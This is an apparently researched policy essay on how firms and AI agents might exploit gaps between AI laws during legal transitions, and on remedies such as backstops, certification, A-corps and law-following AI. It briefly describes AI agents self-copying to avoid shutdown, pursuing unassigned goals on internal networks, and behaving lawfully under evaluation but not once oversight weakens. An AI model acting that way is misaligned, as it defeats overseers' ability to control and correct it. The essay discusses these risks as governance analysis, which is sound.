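SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so Models A and B would fall below it. A frontier developer has heavier duties if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company whose annual revenue first passes that amount in 2027 therefore takes on those duties in 2028, however capable its model already is.

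After that, specific events trigger further duties. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and notify the state after a critical safety incident. In both California and New York, a large developer must also publish a safety framework explaining how it manages the most serious risks. Registration gives New York a list of the developers it supervises, but Kwon and Casper note that California has no similar way to identify them.

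These laws don't regulate most users of AI agents. A company that runs an agent on another developer's model isn't a frontier developer under SB 53, even if it uses the agent to look for less strict laws.

### What a federal override would do

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over conflicting state law. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. If a federal statute displaced parts of SB 53, those parts would stay in California's code, but the state could no longer enforce them.

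The effect on state duties already in force would depend on when the override and the federal duties each began. If the override began when the president signed the bill and the federal duties began 18 months later, large developers could stop filing their reports in California and would have no federal duties in the meantime. Congress could avoid this gap by starting both on the same day. It would also need to say what happens to earlier violations. If a developer had failed to report an incident before the override, a clause preserving existing claims would let California pursue the case. Without that clause, the developer could argue that the state had lost its power to do so.

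None of the leading bills in Congress would create this gap at present. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft). All three would set up a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Keeping those state laws in force matters most under the SAFE AI Act, because most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

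A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have overridden some state laws. After Politico published it in October 2026, Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. None of these proposals had become law by early December. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and a member would have to reintroduce it.

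### Three classes of avoidance

Yew and colleagues group the ways a firm might avoid the EU AI Act by how much of the Act it would escape. A firm might try to stay outside the Act's scope, qualify for an exemption, or accept that the Act applies but aim for a category with lighter duties. The table gives one example of each, with an older precedent from the same paper.

| Class | Example under the AI Act | Precedent |
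|---|---|---|
| Scope | A person abroad turns an AI system's output into a decision, and the firm argues that only the human decision reaches the EU | Seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals after the EU regulated genetic modification |
| Exemption | A firm classes work as scientific research, knowing that the results may later end up in its products | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for research |
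| Category | A developer picks tests on which its model appears less capable, so that the model avoids the systemic-risk class | Chrysler designed a car to count as a light truck under environmental rules |

These are hypotheses about what firms might do. Courts could reject some of these tactics, and the first looks especially vulnerable. According to the Act's preamble, the rule on foreign output exists "to prevent the circumvention of this Regulation", so a judge could easily conclude that the rule still applies when a person merely passes on an AI system's answer.

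Regulators have also narrowed at least one of the gaps. Yew and colleagues warned in June 2025 that firms could claim the exemptions for open-source AI while keeping control of their models, partly because the Act did not define an open-source licence. A month later, the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models ruled out licences with several common restrictions, such as a ban on commercial use or a requirement that companies with many users obtain a separate licence.

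### Models used only by their developer

A developer can also stay in the same country and not sell its model. Kwon and Casper explain that the versions developers use internally often have fewer safeguards and more access than the versions customers get. An internal model might write experimental code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. Users and journalists can report problems with a public product, but regulators may not know an internal model exists.

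The EU AI Act covers some internal use of AI. A company that supplies an AI system for its "own use in the Union" puts it into service, which can trigger the Act without a sale. The main duties for a general-purpose model still depend on whether it is placed on the EU market. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* cites Recital 97, under which a developer that builds its model into a system it markets has also placed the model on the market. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A Californian developer that used a model only for its own research in California would therefore probably have no duties under the Act for that model, even if it was more capable than anything the developer sold in Europe.

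Laws in California and New York directly address developers' internal use of AI models. Large developers must send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from this use, but some of their other duties depend on whether they use a model "extensively", which neither law defines. A developer may change an internal model many times in three months, and neither law specifies which changes require an earlier update. Kwon and Casper found no independent check on what developers report under either law. A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have let regulators request a model's code and weights, but regulators could have enforced the request only when a company released a system externally.

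A developer that postpones a release also postpones the duties that come with it, and can keep using the model internally in the meantime. The delay may be harmless, and extra testing is a good reason for it. But if an agent pursued a goal no person gave it, it might have more access and face less outside scrutiny on the developer's internal network than on a customer's computer.

### Running a model in another country

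Yew and colleagues also suggest that a deployer might move its servers abroad to avoid the AI Act, which covers deployers established in the EU. Moving servers seems to help less than they imply, because a German company that runs its hiring system on servers in Singapore is still established in Germany. If the company itself moved to Singapore, the Act would still apply as long as people used the system's output in the EU. Location could matter more for training, because the reach of EU copyright law is still unsettled.

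Google made a similar argument in an American court when it was sued under Illinois's biometric privacy law, saying that its conduct had taken place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address. This was only an early ruling under a different kind of law, but it suggests that moving servers out of a state won't necessarily put a company beyond the reach of that state's law.

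Enforcement is harder. Under the omnibus, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies it supervises that refuse an inspection or withhold information. A company with a yearly turnover of €365 million could owe up to €50,000 a day. That is a serious threat to a company that earns money in Europe, but it would do little to deter a judgment-proof agent.

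The thresholds in these laws also count the computing used to train a model but not the computing used to run it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a model can become more capable by doing more computing for each answer. In one of its examples, an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the model works longer on each problem. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations would be well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

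Regulators could ask cloud companies to watch how customers run models, though someone who runs an open model on their own hardware doesn't need a cloud company. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling how models are run and finds that 15 could build on technology already in commercial use, but only if the company running the model cooperates. Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a highly capable state that runs models itself.

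### Cases and threats

There were few documented cases of avoidance when Yew and colleagues wrote in June 2025, but the duties for general-purpose models did not begin until that August, so this is weak evidence of how firms will behave.

The best-known cases of AI products being withheld from the EU involved other EU laws. In June 2024 Apple said it would not release Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the EU that year because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025. In July 2024 Meta told the news site Axios that it would not release its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, in the EU. Axios reported that the obstacle was data protection law, not the AI Act. In the game that Lancieri and colleagues describe, both companies chose exit over evasion, though Apple's exit was temporary.

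OpenAI warned in 2023 that it might leave the EU, but it still offers its products there. Meta's refusal in July 2025 to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models was neither a withdrawal from the EU nor a threat to withdraw. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way, and it can expect more requests for information.

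Yew and colleagues also describe a company trying to change who falls under a rule before it passes. Workday, which makes recruitment software, proposed that AI policies should apply only when AI is a "controlling" factor in an important decision. An employer that used its software to rank applicants could then argue that the policy didn't apply because a manager had made the final choice. Neither company would have to move a server or withhold a product to make that argument.

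## How AI rules can be written with transitions in mind

Legislators can't foresee every gap that a change of law or government will open, but they can make gaps less rewarding to use. In the economic model of the decision to move, moving is profitable if bT − m − pL > 0. A rule can lower the monthly gain b, shorten the window T or raise the moving cost m. It can also raise p, the chance of a later penalty, or L, the loss if that penalty is imposed. Governments have used several of the tools below on companies for decades, but those designed for AI agents have mostly not been put into practice.

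### A floor under the lightest rule

A backstop rule takes effect when another jurisdiction's rule is too light. The global minimum tax, which most of the world's governments agreed on in 2021, works this way. It sets a floor of 15% for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million.

Suppose a German group reports €100 million of profit in a haven that taxes it at 5%. The group pays the haven €5 million, which is €10 million short of the 15% floor. (Real calculations first deduct an allowance for local staff and equipment.) The haven may collect the missing €10 million itself through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, Germany collects the money from the parent company under the "income inclusion rule". If Germany had no such rule, other countries where the group operates could collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule".

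At a German tax rate of about 30%, the group used to save €25 million by moving the profit and now saves €15 million. The minimum tax therefore lowers b even if the haven never changes its law. A new charter zone with a tax rate of zero would offer this group nothing extra, because the top-up would rise to €15 million. A backstop is unusually well suited to transitions because governments don't need to know where the next gap will open. A haven also has a reason to raise its rate, since another government may collect any tax it forgoes below the floor.

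The minimum tax proved vulnerable to pressure from the world's largest economy. On 5 January 2026, 147 countries and jurisdictions agreed on a package that lets it coexist with American tax law, according to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026). Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) explains that the package exempts groups with an American parent from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. The justification was that American law already taxes these groups' domestic and foreign profits adequately. The exemption applies to fiscal years starting in 2026 or later. Only the United States qualified when governments announced it, according to the accounting network RSM.

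If the group in the example were American, other countries could no longer use those two rules to collect the €10 million. The haven could still collect it through a domestic top-up tax, because American groups remain subject to those taxes abroad, according to Grant Thornton's *Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package for global minimum tax agreed*. But a haven that wants American business now has less reason to collect it. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign income, but it lets a company average its taxes across countries, so high taxes in Germany can make up for low taxes in the haven. A review of the package is due by 2029, according to the Indonesian tax consultancy MUC (2026).

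An exemption like this would do even more damage to a backstop for AI, because most of the leading developers are American.

### Certifying countries

The proposal closest to a minimum tax for AI would make access to foreign markets depend on certified oversight at home. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of individual firms. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to them. National regulators would still supervise the firms, so a country with leading developers would not have to reveal their secrets to foreign inspectors.

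Suppose a firm would gain 10 a month from lighter rules in an uncertified country but lose 30 a month in profits from customers in certified ones. In the model, its b is −20, so moving would not be worthwhile however long the window lasted. An agent that needs no foreign customers would not face this loss, though it would still need computing power.

The proposal borrows from the international bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and money laundering. Such bodies often struggle because each state would rather leave the burden of enforcement to others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A country that kept importing from uncertified countries would lose its own certificate, so states could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together.

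*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only states with certified AI regulation be allowed to import advanced chips. Chips are easier to control than software because many steps of their supply chain have only one to three companies worldwide. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that today's export controls depend on checks they don't provide, such as detecting chips that reach a banned buyer through a third country. An export ban also comes too late if a region secedes with a large data centre already on its territory.

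A certifier would currently find few complete systems to approve. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that 11 of the 20 have provisions in all four areas it examines, but that binding duties on model developers are rare. The bodies with enforcement powers are also generally not the ones responsible for AI. A certificate based on statutes alone would therefore overstate how much oversight exists. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI governance, partly addresses this when it grades countries' rules on AI agents, by giving its top two grades only to countries where regulators have taken action.

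Certificates would also need a rule for changes of government. One option is for a certificate to lapse 90 days after a new authority takes over, unless it can show that it has inspectors and still holds the old regulator's records. A breakaway region could receive a provisional certificate on the same terms. A short deadline would cut off residents who may not have wanted the change, while a long one would give companies time to exploit the gap in oversight.

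### Counting from the announcement

A law usually applies from a date after it passes, which gives everyone time to rearrange their affairs. Legislators can remove much of this opportunity by announcing that a duty, once enacted, will apply from the day of the announcement. British governments often do this when they close a tax loophole.

In the version of the model where software has cut the cost of moving to 5, moving is worth 15. Suppose the government announces on the first day that a law expected in six months will recover any gain made in the meantime. If the law has a 50% chance of passing, the expected gain falls from 60 to 30, and the value of moving becomes 30 − 5 − 40 = −15. Moving stops being worthwhile once the planner thinks the law has more than a 25% chance of passing.

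This effect depends on whether the announcement is credible. In 2013 a new Australian government inherited a backlog of more than 90 tax changes that earlier governments had announced but never enacted. Companies had to choose between complying with rules that weren't yet law and risking having to pay more tax later. Transitions make such announcements less credible because the ministers who make them may leave office before enacting them.

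Colorado, like the EU with its 2026 delay, has rewarded companies that put off complying with AI rules. It passed an AI law in 2024, then replaced it with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the replacement requires disclosure when AI is used in important decisions but drops the earlier duties on impact assessments and discrimination.

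Backdating suits civil duties such as registration, record-keeping and repayment of gains, but most legal systems forbid retroactive criminal penalties. It also works poorly against a party that has spent its gains and has nothing else to lose, so regulators could ask for a deposit from anyone who relies on the lighter rule while a bill is pending, and return it if the bill fails.

Grandfathering can use the announcement date too. If only systems in use before that date qualify, nobody can gain the exemption by rushing a system into use after the announcement. The exemption could end after a fixed period, such as six months, or earlier if the system's owner or underlying model changes. This would be much tighter than the EU AI Act's open-ended exemption for older high-risk systems, but it would still allow time for operators with real difficulties, such as a hospital that needs to retest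 its software.

### Clauses that outlive a regulator

Continuity clauses keep old statutes in force, but an AI regulator also needs working powers to enforce them. A law could specify who takes over if the regulator is abolished or stops functioning. It could require developers to keep their logs until the successor has reviewed them, with a copy held by a court or a second agency. It could also suspend deadlines for bringing a case while no authority can bring one.

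These clauses mainly keep p from falling sharply. A separate copy matters because the agency holding the records may delete them, as FinCEN plans to do with company ownership records. But thieves could steal a copy of everything, and a secret police force might be tempted to use it, as East Germany's reformers feared when they agreed to destroy the Stasi's magnetic tapes.

The power to shut down an AI system is harder to hand over safely. If it disappears along with the regulator, an agent can keep running unsupervised. If it passes automatically to whoever occupies the regulator's building, the leaders of a coup could switch off a newspaper's computers or threaten to disable a rival's hospital. Requiring approval from two bodies, such as the regulator and a court in another city, would make such abuse harder. It would also slow a shutdown in an emergency, so the law might let either body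 suspend a system for a few days but require both to approve a longer shutdown.

A new government can repeal all of these clauses, so they are most useful in the first weeks of a transition, before it has had time to legislate.

### Judging an arrangement by its purpose

A specific rule can close only the gaps its drafters think of, so many countries also have a general anti-avoidance rule for tax. Britain's, adopted in 2013, targets arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. A 2010 American statute requires a transaction to change the taxpayer's economic position and to serve a substantial purpose apart from saving federal income tax.

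An AI law could similarly say that a duty still applies if a company rearranges its business mainly to escape it. For example, if a firm transferred its hiring software to a new foreign subsidiary a week before an audit duty began, but the same people kept using it for the same decisions, a regulator could still demand the audit.

The rule would raise p for conduct that complies with every specific provision. The SocioHack results suggest that heavier penalties alone may do little against such conduct. The rule would work best with an objective test, such as whether a business would have made the same arrangement without the lighter rule, so that a court would not have to decide what an AI agent intended.

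Critics object that people can't know in advance what a vague rule forbids. The objection is especially serious after a change of government, when officials could use the rule against businesses that supported their predecessors. The rule would be less unfair if a firm that broke it had to meet the duty it tried to avoid but faced no added punishment. Regulators could also give binding answers in advance to firms that describe their plans.

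Such rules can also be slow. Canada enacted one for tax in 1988, and its Supreme Court first interpreted it in 2005. A dispute that lasts years won't deter an agent that needs a company for three months. For short-lived arrangements, a regulator would need the power to apply the duty provisionally while the case continues.

### Substance when there are no staff

Substance requirements can work faster, because a regulator can check them when a company registers. But they fit an AI-run company badly, because it may have no employees and may run its software in several countries at once.

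A more suitable version would require a resident human with the authority and technical means to stop the agent, assets in the country to pay for likely harm, and logs that local inspectors can read. Each registration would cost more, which raises m, and the continuing expense would lower b. If employing the resident human costs 8 a month, a monthly gain of 10 falls to 2.

A company could still hire a supervisor who does nothing. An inspector could check for this by asking the supervisor to stop the agent during a visit. The requirement would be expensive for a small business with a harmless agent, so it makes more sense for companies above a certain size or in riskier fields.

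### Tying an agent to an owner

All of these rules require someone to find out who is behind an agent's actions. In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose a new legal entity for this, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. Unlike the algorithmic entity that LoPucki feared, it would always have owners whose names the authorities know.

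The A-corp is meant to provide two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects each action to a human principal. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can give the units themselves a reason to behave.

Thin identification would rely on digital signatures:

1. The owners register the A-corp, and an AI manager receives a secret key that lets it act for the company.
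2. The manager gives other AIs limited permissions. One might be allowed only to read network settings, while another may spend up to $100.
3. A bank or supplier checks each signature against a public registry before dealing with the agent.
4. If something goes wrong, investigators trace the permission back to the manager's key and then to the owners.

Thick identification is more speculative. AI agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. Its manager would have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because others might waste its assets or expose it to lawsuits. Badly run A-corps would go out of business, and Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents that respond to fines. Nobody has tested this prediction on a working market of A-corps.

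The scheme would raise p by making actions traceable, and raise L for an agent that controls assets it wants to keep. But its designers favour limited liability, so owners who regularly withdraw the profits could leave little to compensate victims. Minimum capital requirements would help, as they would for any company with too few assets to pay damages.

Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary registration to be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check its credentials, and a money launderer wouldn't want to. They would require AI agents that take significant actions to present credentials, and businesses to check them. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm.

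Under these rules, an agent that copied itself onto another server to avoid shutdown would have trouble buying computing power without an A-corp. But this protection depends on sellers checking that buyers have one, and an agent using stolen or privately owned hardware may not need a seller.

### Registered agents and changing law

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which addresses changes in the law more directly. AULA registers AI agents as legal objects attached to one or more identified legal persons. Machine-readable legal documents set each agent's authority, and software checks them as the agent acts. These documents can include a clause that applies the statutes and court decisions in force at the time.

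Suppose a ban on a type of data transfer takes effect at midnight. An agent working from last month's instructions might keep sending data until somebody updated the instructions. Under AULA, software could block a transfer at one minute past midnight. For registered agents, T could shrink from months to the time it takes to update the system's sources of law, though a mistake in those sources would spread just as quickly.

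Attaching an agent to a legal person doesn't by itself identify a human, because the legal person can be a company. If that company is an algorithmic entity, the agent can't be traced through it to a human. The A-corp avoids this problem by requiring human owners, and an AULA registry could adopt the same requirement.

### If one registry defects

Both schemes weaken if a registry sells credentials without checking who is behind them. Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries recognise each other's A-corps if they meet minimum standards. If other countries kept accepting such a registry's credentials, agents from anywhere could register there and operate almost everywhere, much as companies already choose their corporate law.

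Websites have faced a similar problem. Browsers decide whether a site is genuine by checking a digital certificate from a trusted company, and Arbel and colleagues model their registry on this system. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company, and issued false certificates for Google and others. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks. The Dutch government, which had also relied on DigiNotar, had to replace the certificates on its own websites.

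The response was fast because a handful of browser makers could act for most of the web. Governments would take longer to reject another country's registry, particularly an ally's. They could limit the harm to honest businesses by accepting credentials issued before a cut-off date and rechecking the rest.

Secession makes the problem harder because a digital signature proves only that the signer had the right key. If officials in a breakaway region copy the registry's key, they can issue credentials that look exactly like the lawful government's. Other countries would need to agree on which registry to trust, and software can't settle that for them. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of AULA's limits and leave open how its registry should be governed.

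Either scheme could survive one defection if the main markets and cloud providers refused the registry's credentials. Agents could still trade with each other outside the scheme, but would find it harder to rent computers or turn their earnings into ordinary money.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that legal restraint should be built into the agent itself, so that it is loyal to its principal only within the law. Such an agent would refuse to carry out even a lawful order by illegal means. They call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen".

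Advocates of law-following AI care most about agents that work for governments. A human official asked to do something illegal may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, but an agent that only does what its principal wants has no such reason to refuse. Lawsuits afterwards are a weak substitute, because governments and officials are often immune. Few participants disputed this at a workshop that included more than forty scholars, according to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). They disagreed more about private companies. Some thought liability could work well there, while sceptics pointed out that insurance against cyberattacks seems not to have made companies much more secure.

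O'Keefe and colleagues propose that regulators test AI agents before governments use them in sensitive roles. They are less certain what to require for private users, and suggest liability or disclosure as possible alternatives to a permit. Courts could let people cancel contracts that a lawless agent induced them to sign. Government AI agents could refuse to deal with other agents that haven't passed a law-following test.

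Unlike the other tools, this one doesn't need to change the terms of the model. A law-following agent would reject an illegal move however large the gain and however small the chance of a penalty. It could still practise regulatory arbitrage, but a general anti-avoidance rule would make some of it legally ineffective. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises a related difficulty, that acts which are harmless when humans do them may cause harm when AI systems do them at great speed or scale.

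Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, worries that agents might learn to appear law-abiding during evaluation and break the law once oversight weakens. Oversight is likely to weaken during a transition, so tests would need to include scenarios in which a regulator has closed or an inspector has stopped replying, and compare the agent's conduct before and after.

### When two governments claim authority

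The proposal assumes that an agent can find out what the law is. When the law is unclear, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the agent might predict how a court would rule, without counting on bribing the judge or hiding evidence. In a secession, each side may have its own courts, so the agent would first have to decide which side's rulings to predict.

Suppose a region declares independence, and an AI agent runs the payroll and tax payments of its largest port. The regional government orders the agent to send taxes to a new treasury. The national government calls this theft. Four simple rules would give the agent different instructions:

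| Rule | What the port's agent would do | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the recognised government | Keep paying the national treasury | A foreign ministry can publish the answer in advance | Countries may disagree, and local staff may face arrest |
| Obey the government in control | Pay the regional treasury once it controls the port | Local services are more likely to continue | Anyone who seizes power gains the agents too |
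| Obey the stricter law | Find no answer, because each side demands what the other forbids | Works when one side bans something the other merely permits | Either side can stop an activity by banning it |
| Pause and ask a human | Hold the tax money and contact its principal | Avoids an irreversible mistake | The principal may have chosen a side, and delay can do harm |

Judges have faced the same question about unlawful governments and disagreed on the answer. For AI agents, recognition is probably the best starting point when an order would help either side win. Giving authority to whoever is in control would make a coup more rewarding, because its leaders could take over thousands of obedient agents without persuading any officials.

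Recognition would be too blunt a test for everyday matters. Residents need wages and medicines whoever governs, so the agent should continue with routine tasks that both sides allow. It could follow the stricter rule where possible, for example by keeping safety records for five years when one government requires three and the other five. It should pause and ask before making large transfers of money or doing anything else that is hard to reverse.

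The law or the agent's contract would have to name the human in advance, with a substitute outside the disputed territory. Pausing also needs a limit. If every agent at every port and power station stopped at once, the interruption could be worse than many of the decisions they were avoiding. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the forecast *AI 2027*, which suggests that military AI could sit out an ambiguous constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. That may be wise for weapons, but an agent that supplies an army with fuel affects the outcome even if it does nothing.

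Above all, the agent shouldn't choose which government to obey. If it could, it might use a disputed border for regulatory arbitrage by picking the government with the lighter law. Setting the order of authority before a dispute begins removes that choice, though someone must update that order after the dispute ends.

Even within one country, a court ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. To prevent a single judge from having this power, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of randomly chosen judges hear such disputes first. They leave open whether an agent in the executive branch could refuse to follow the president's interpretation of the law.

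### Testing a draft law with models

Governments could use AI models to find loopholes in a law before it takes effect. A drafting office could give several models the bill, the law it would replace and the relevant rules of neighbouring countries. Each model would play a firm, or an agent working for one, and try to keep the firm's profits without meeting the bill's purpose. Lawyers would check the results, amend the text and run the test again.

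Models used to test new rules for gaps need the old law as much as the new one. East Germany's transfer-rouble gap came from three separate changes, so testing any one of them alone might have missed it. The models should also get a calendar showing when each duty begins and each exemption ends, because a gap that lasts a day may be harmless, but one that lasts six months could bring in enough money to cover the cost of a move. The tests should include scenarios in which the regulator loses its staff.

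Such testing mainly reduces T, and sometimes brings it to zero by removing a gap before anyone can use it. It would cost little compared with most legislation. But if a draft contains ten loopholes and the test finds six, an opponent with a better model may find the other four. Running several models helps less if they learned from similar data and overlook the same things.

Models also produce schemes that don't work, so lawyers would spend much of their time rejecting false alarms. Publishing the results would let outside experts check them, but it would also give companies a list of loopholes before parliament could close them. The drafting office could keep open loopholes confidential for a fixed period, as software companies do with security flaws, and then publish them. If they were never published, officials might be tempted to leave one open to benefit a friend.

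### Overreach and conflicts between states

Rules that apply to an activity across borders can restrict people they weren't meant to cover. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to limit foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company couldn't block users by nationality at short notice, partly because some foreign nationals were working legally in the United States. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), it therefore disabled the models for everyone. Two weeks later, the government exempted certain trusted partners and the company's foreign employees from the controls on the more specialised model. International access to the other model returned on 1 July.

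The case concerned national security rather than arbitrage, but a backstop for AI could fail in the same way. If a country lost its certificate on a Friday, foreign suppliers might cut off its hospitals by Monday, along with the developer that caused the problem. Advance notice would protect the hospitals, but it would also give the developer time to move.

States can also give a company incompatible orders. Since 1996, EU law has forbidden European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, so a company that does business in both the EU and the United States may be unable to obey both. AI certification could produce similar conflicts if one state demanded a model for inspection and another banned its export. If certifying countries split into two rival groups, perhaps led by the United States and China, firms could still choose the group with the lighter standard.

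### The value of being able to leave

Moving to a lighter rule is sometimes the right thing to do. The independent Russian television channel TV Rain suspended its broadcasts in March 2022, when Russia introduced prison sentences for what it called false information about its army. The channel resumed broadcasting from Latvia that July. Latvia revoked the channel's licence in December, and it obtained a Dutch one the following month. Its move fits the definition of regulatory arbitrage because its journalism stayed much the same.

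Without gaps between jurisdictions, those journalists would have had nowhere to go. Governments also have a reason to treat people and businesses well if they may leave. Tiebout's argument for competition between local governments depends on this, and it is stronger for a dictatorship than for a town with high taxes.

Legislators could protect the freedom to leave a jurisdiction by aiming the strictest rules at agents with no identifiable principal and at activities that can seriously harm people elsewhere. A newspaper that uses an AI agent to move its archive abroad would then have little to fear from a certification scheme. Registration is more troubling. Under the A-corp proposal, a supplier would normally see only that an agent has a valid credential, and investigators would need legal process to learn who owns it. That requirement protects a dissident only if the courts overseeing the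 investigators are independent, and a new government may replace the judges within weeks.
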